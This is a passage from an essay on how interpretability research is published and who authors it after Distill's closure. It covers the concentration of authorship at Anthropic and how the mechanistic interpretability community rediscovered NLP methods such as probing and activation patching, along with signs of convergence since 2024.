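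The article on t-SNE, a method from 2008, did a similar job for the method's users. As Oderinwale pointed out, a scientist who meets t-SNE in an applied paper usually learns which settings the researchers chose, but not why they chose them or how the method compares with others. The Distill article let readers change the settings and see how the picture changed.

People still write explanations like these, but in scattered places. Nanda posted his video walkthrough on his own site. ICLR's blog track publishes some, and universities produce others for teaching. The lab of David Bau, who once reviewed the activation atlas for Distill, runs a course that covers *A Mathematical Framework*. The students also read a primer by Javier Ferrando, which gives them a common notation for the rest of the course. An author with a few hundred spare hours could have turned any of these into a Distill article.

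A student with a finished explanation or a small result can't submit it to the Thread. Other ways to contribute, such as Anthropic's fellowship programme or an invited comment, require Anthropic to choose the person first. A master's student wrote one of the invited comments on the induction heads paper. Everyone else posts follow-up work elsewhere, often on a forum. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists posts tagged "transformer circuits" that include software tools and an open-source replication of one of Anthropic's methods from October 2024. Some of this work is useful, but a reader of the original paper may never learn of it.

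### Who the authors were

Distill was less open in practice than it may seem. By Kent Anderson's count, people at Google held 21 of the 26 authorships on its first ten articles. *Zoom In* had six authors, all at OpenAI.

The Thread is still much narrower, judging by a rough comparison based on four of its main papers from 2021 to 2023. Elhage and colleagues' mathematical framework has 25 authors, Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads has 26, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, the sparse autoencoder paper (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), has 24. All three list Anthropic as the only affiliation. The superposition paper has 16 authors and also lists Harvard, where Martin Wattenberg works. Of these 91 authorships, apparently just one came from outside Anthropic, whereas about one in five in Anderson's count came from outside Google.

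Both samples are small, and the Thread's leaves out everything after 2023. People would also expect few outsiders on a company's website. When Distill closed, university students lost a journal where they could submit an article and an editor had to answer, though few had succeeded because the standard was so high.

Joint work has survived better. Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems in interpretability has 29 authors from about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, several non-profits, and universities on four continents. One author, Stephen Casper, had suggested the year before that Anthropic's research might amount to safety washing. A paper like this would look odd on any one company's site, and the group published it in a journal instead. Neutral venues still exist, but mostly for conventional papers. In their much larger sample, Strauss and colleagues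 found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the companies and universities, although people often move between them.

### Two communities studying the same models

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue that who reads whom has affected the research. They describe two communities that studied the insides of language models for years with little contact. One grew out of natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. Its members were publishing studies of neural networks by 2016, started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and got their own track at the field's main conference, ACL, in 2020. The other grew up around Olah's Circuits work and called its research mechanistic interpretability.

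The second community repeated some of the first one's work. The clearest case is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see whether it can recover information such as a word's part of speech. Language researchers used probes widely in the 2010s but then found that they could be misleading. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a high score might reflect the probe more than the network. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2023 Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Someone who reinvents probing without reading the earlier work can easily repeat the original mistake.

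Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another, has a similar history. In a popular guide to the field, Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe traced its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Nanda also classed the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that by then "mechanistic" often described the people who wrote a paper better than the methods in it. Sparse autoencoders caused great excitement after Anthropic's 2023 paper, though language researchers had been working on sparse encodings since at least 2018.

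Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and several of the complaints they collected were social media posts. They sorted papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and didn't count how often rediscovery happened. But the dates are easy to check, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were fair to the newcomers. They credited the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how two heads work together. They also discussed their account with Olah and Nanda.

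Their explanation starts with computer vision, which dominated machine learning when Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. At that year's ICML, papers citing the main vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the ACL conferences by more than three to one. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a network's answer, and Olah wanted a name that set circuits apart from them. That distinction made sense in vision, but when the Circuits researchers switched to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people were already studying neurons and attention heads.

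The newcomers who followed them often came from outside language research, or outside machine learning, and many had taken up the subject because they feared that AI could destroy humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all. Many language researchers didn't know these discussions were happening, and the newcomers may have mistaken their absence for a lack of interest. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so new people were unlikely to discover the older work.

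The older research was known within its own field. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of citations at language conferences, found that other language researchers often cited interpretability papers.

Company websites were therefore only part of the cause, and the forums probably mattered more. A journal with a wide choice of reviewers could have helped, because reviewers say things like "this was done in 2018". But Distill might not have found the right reviewers, as its strongest connections were in vision. The language conferences had also discouraged some people with their restrictions on preprints, which ACL has since relaxed.

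### Signs of contact since 2024

Saphra and Wiegreffe already saw the two groups growing closer in 2024. Longtime language researchers were speaking at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and many had adopted the fashionable "mechanistic" label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe gave cynical, half-joking reasons for this, including grants, students and free pizza. They also noted that the newer community had started submitting to general machine learning conferences but still mostly avoided specialist language venues.

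That has changed at least a little. In 2025 BlackboxNLP published the paper on Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, a collaboration between company researchers and a university student. The same year, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote that the clash had led to productive dialogue. But they relied heavily on Saphra and Wiegreffe for the history and offered little new evidence of the dialogue.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is better evidence. Its authors include Saphra, other longtime language researchers, people from the AI company Martian, and one researcher with posts at both MIT and Anthropic. The survey traces sparse autoencoders to 1990s work on sparse coding, covers the older literature on probes at length, and states that the scattered communities have increasingly converged.

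Barez, Wu and their co-authors colour-code their references, using orange for formally published work and green for preprints, blog posts and anything else without formal peer review. They warn readers not to assume that the green items are worse, since some come from leading research organisations and may have had substantial internal review. They still advise caution because these items haven't been formally peer reviewed.
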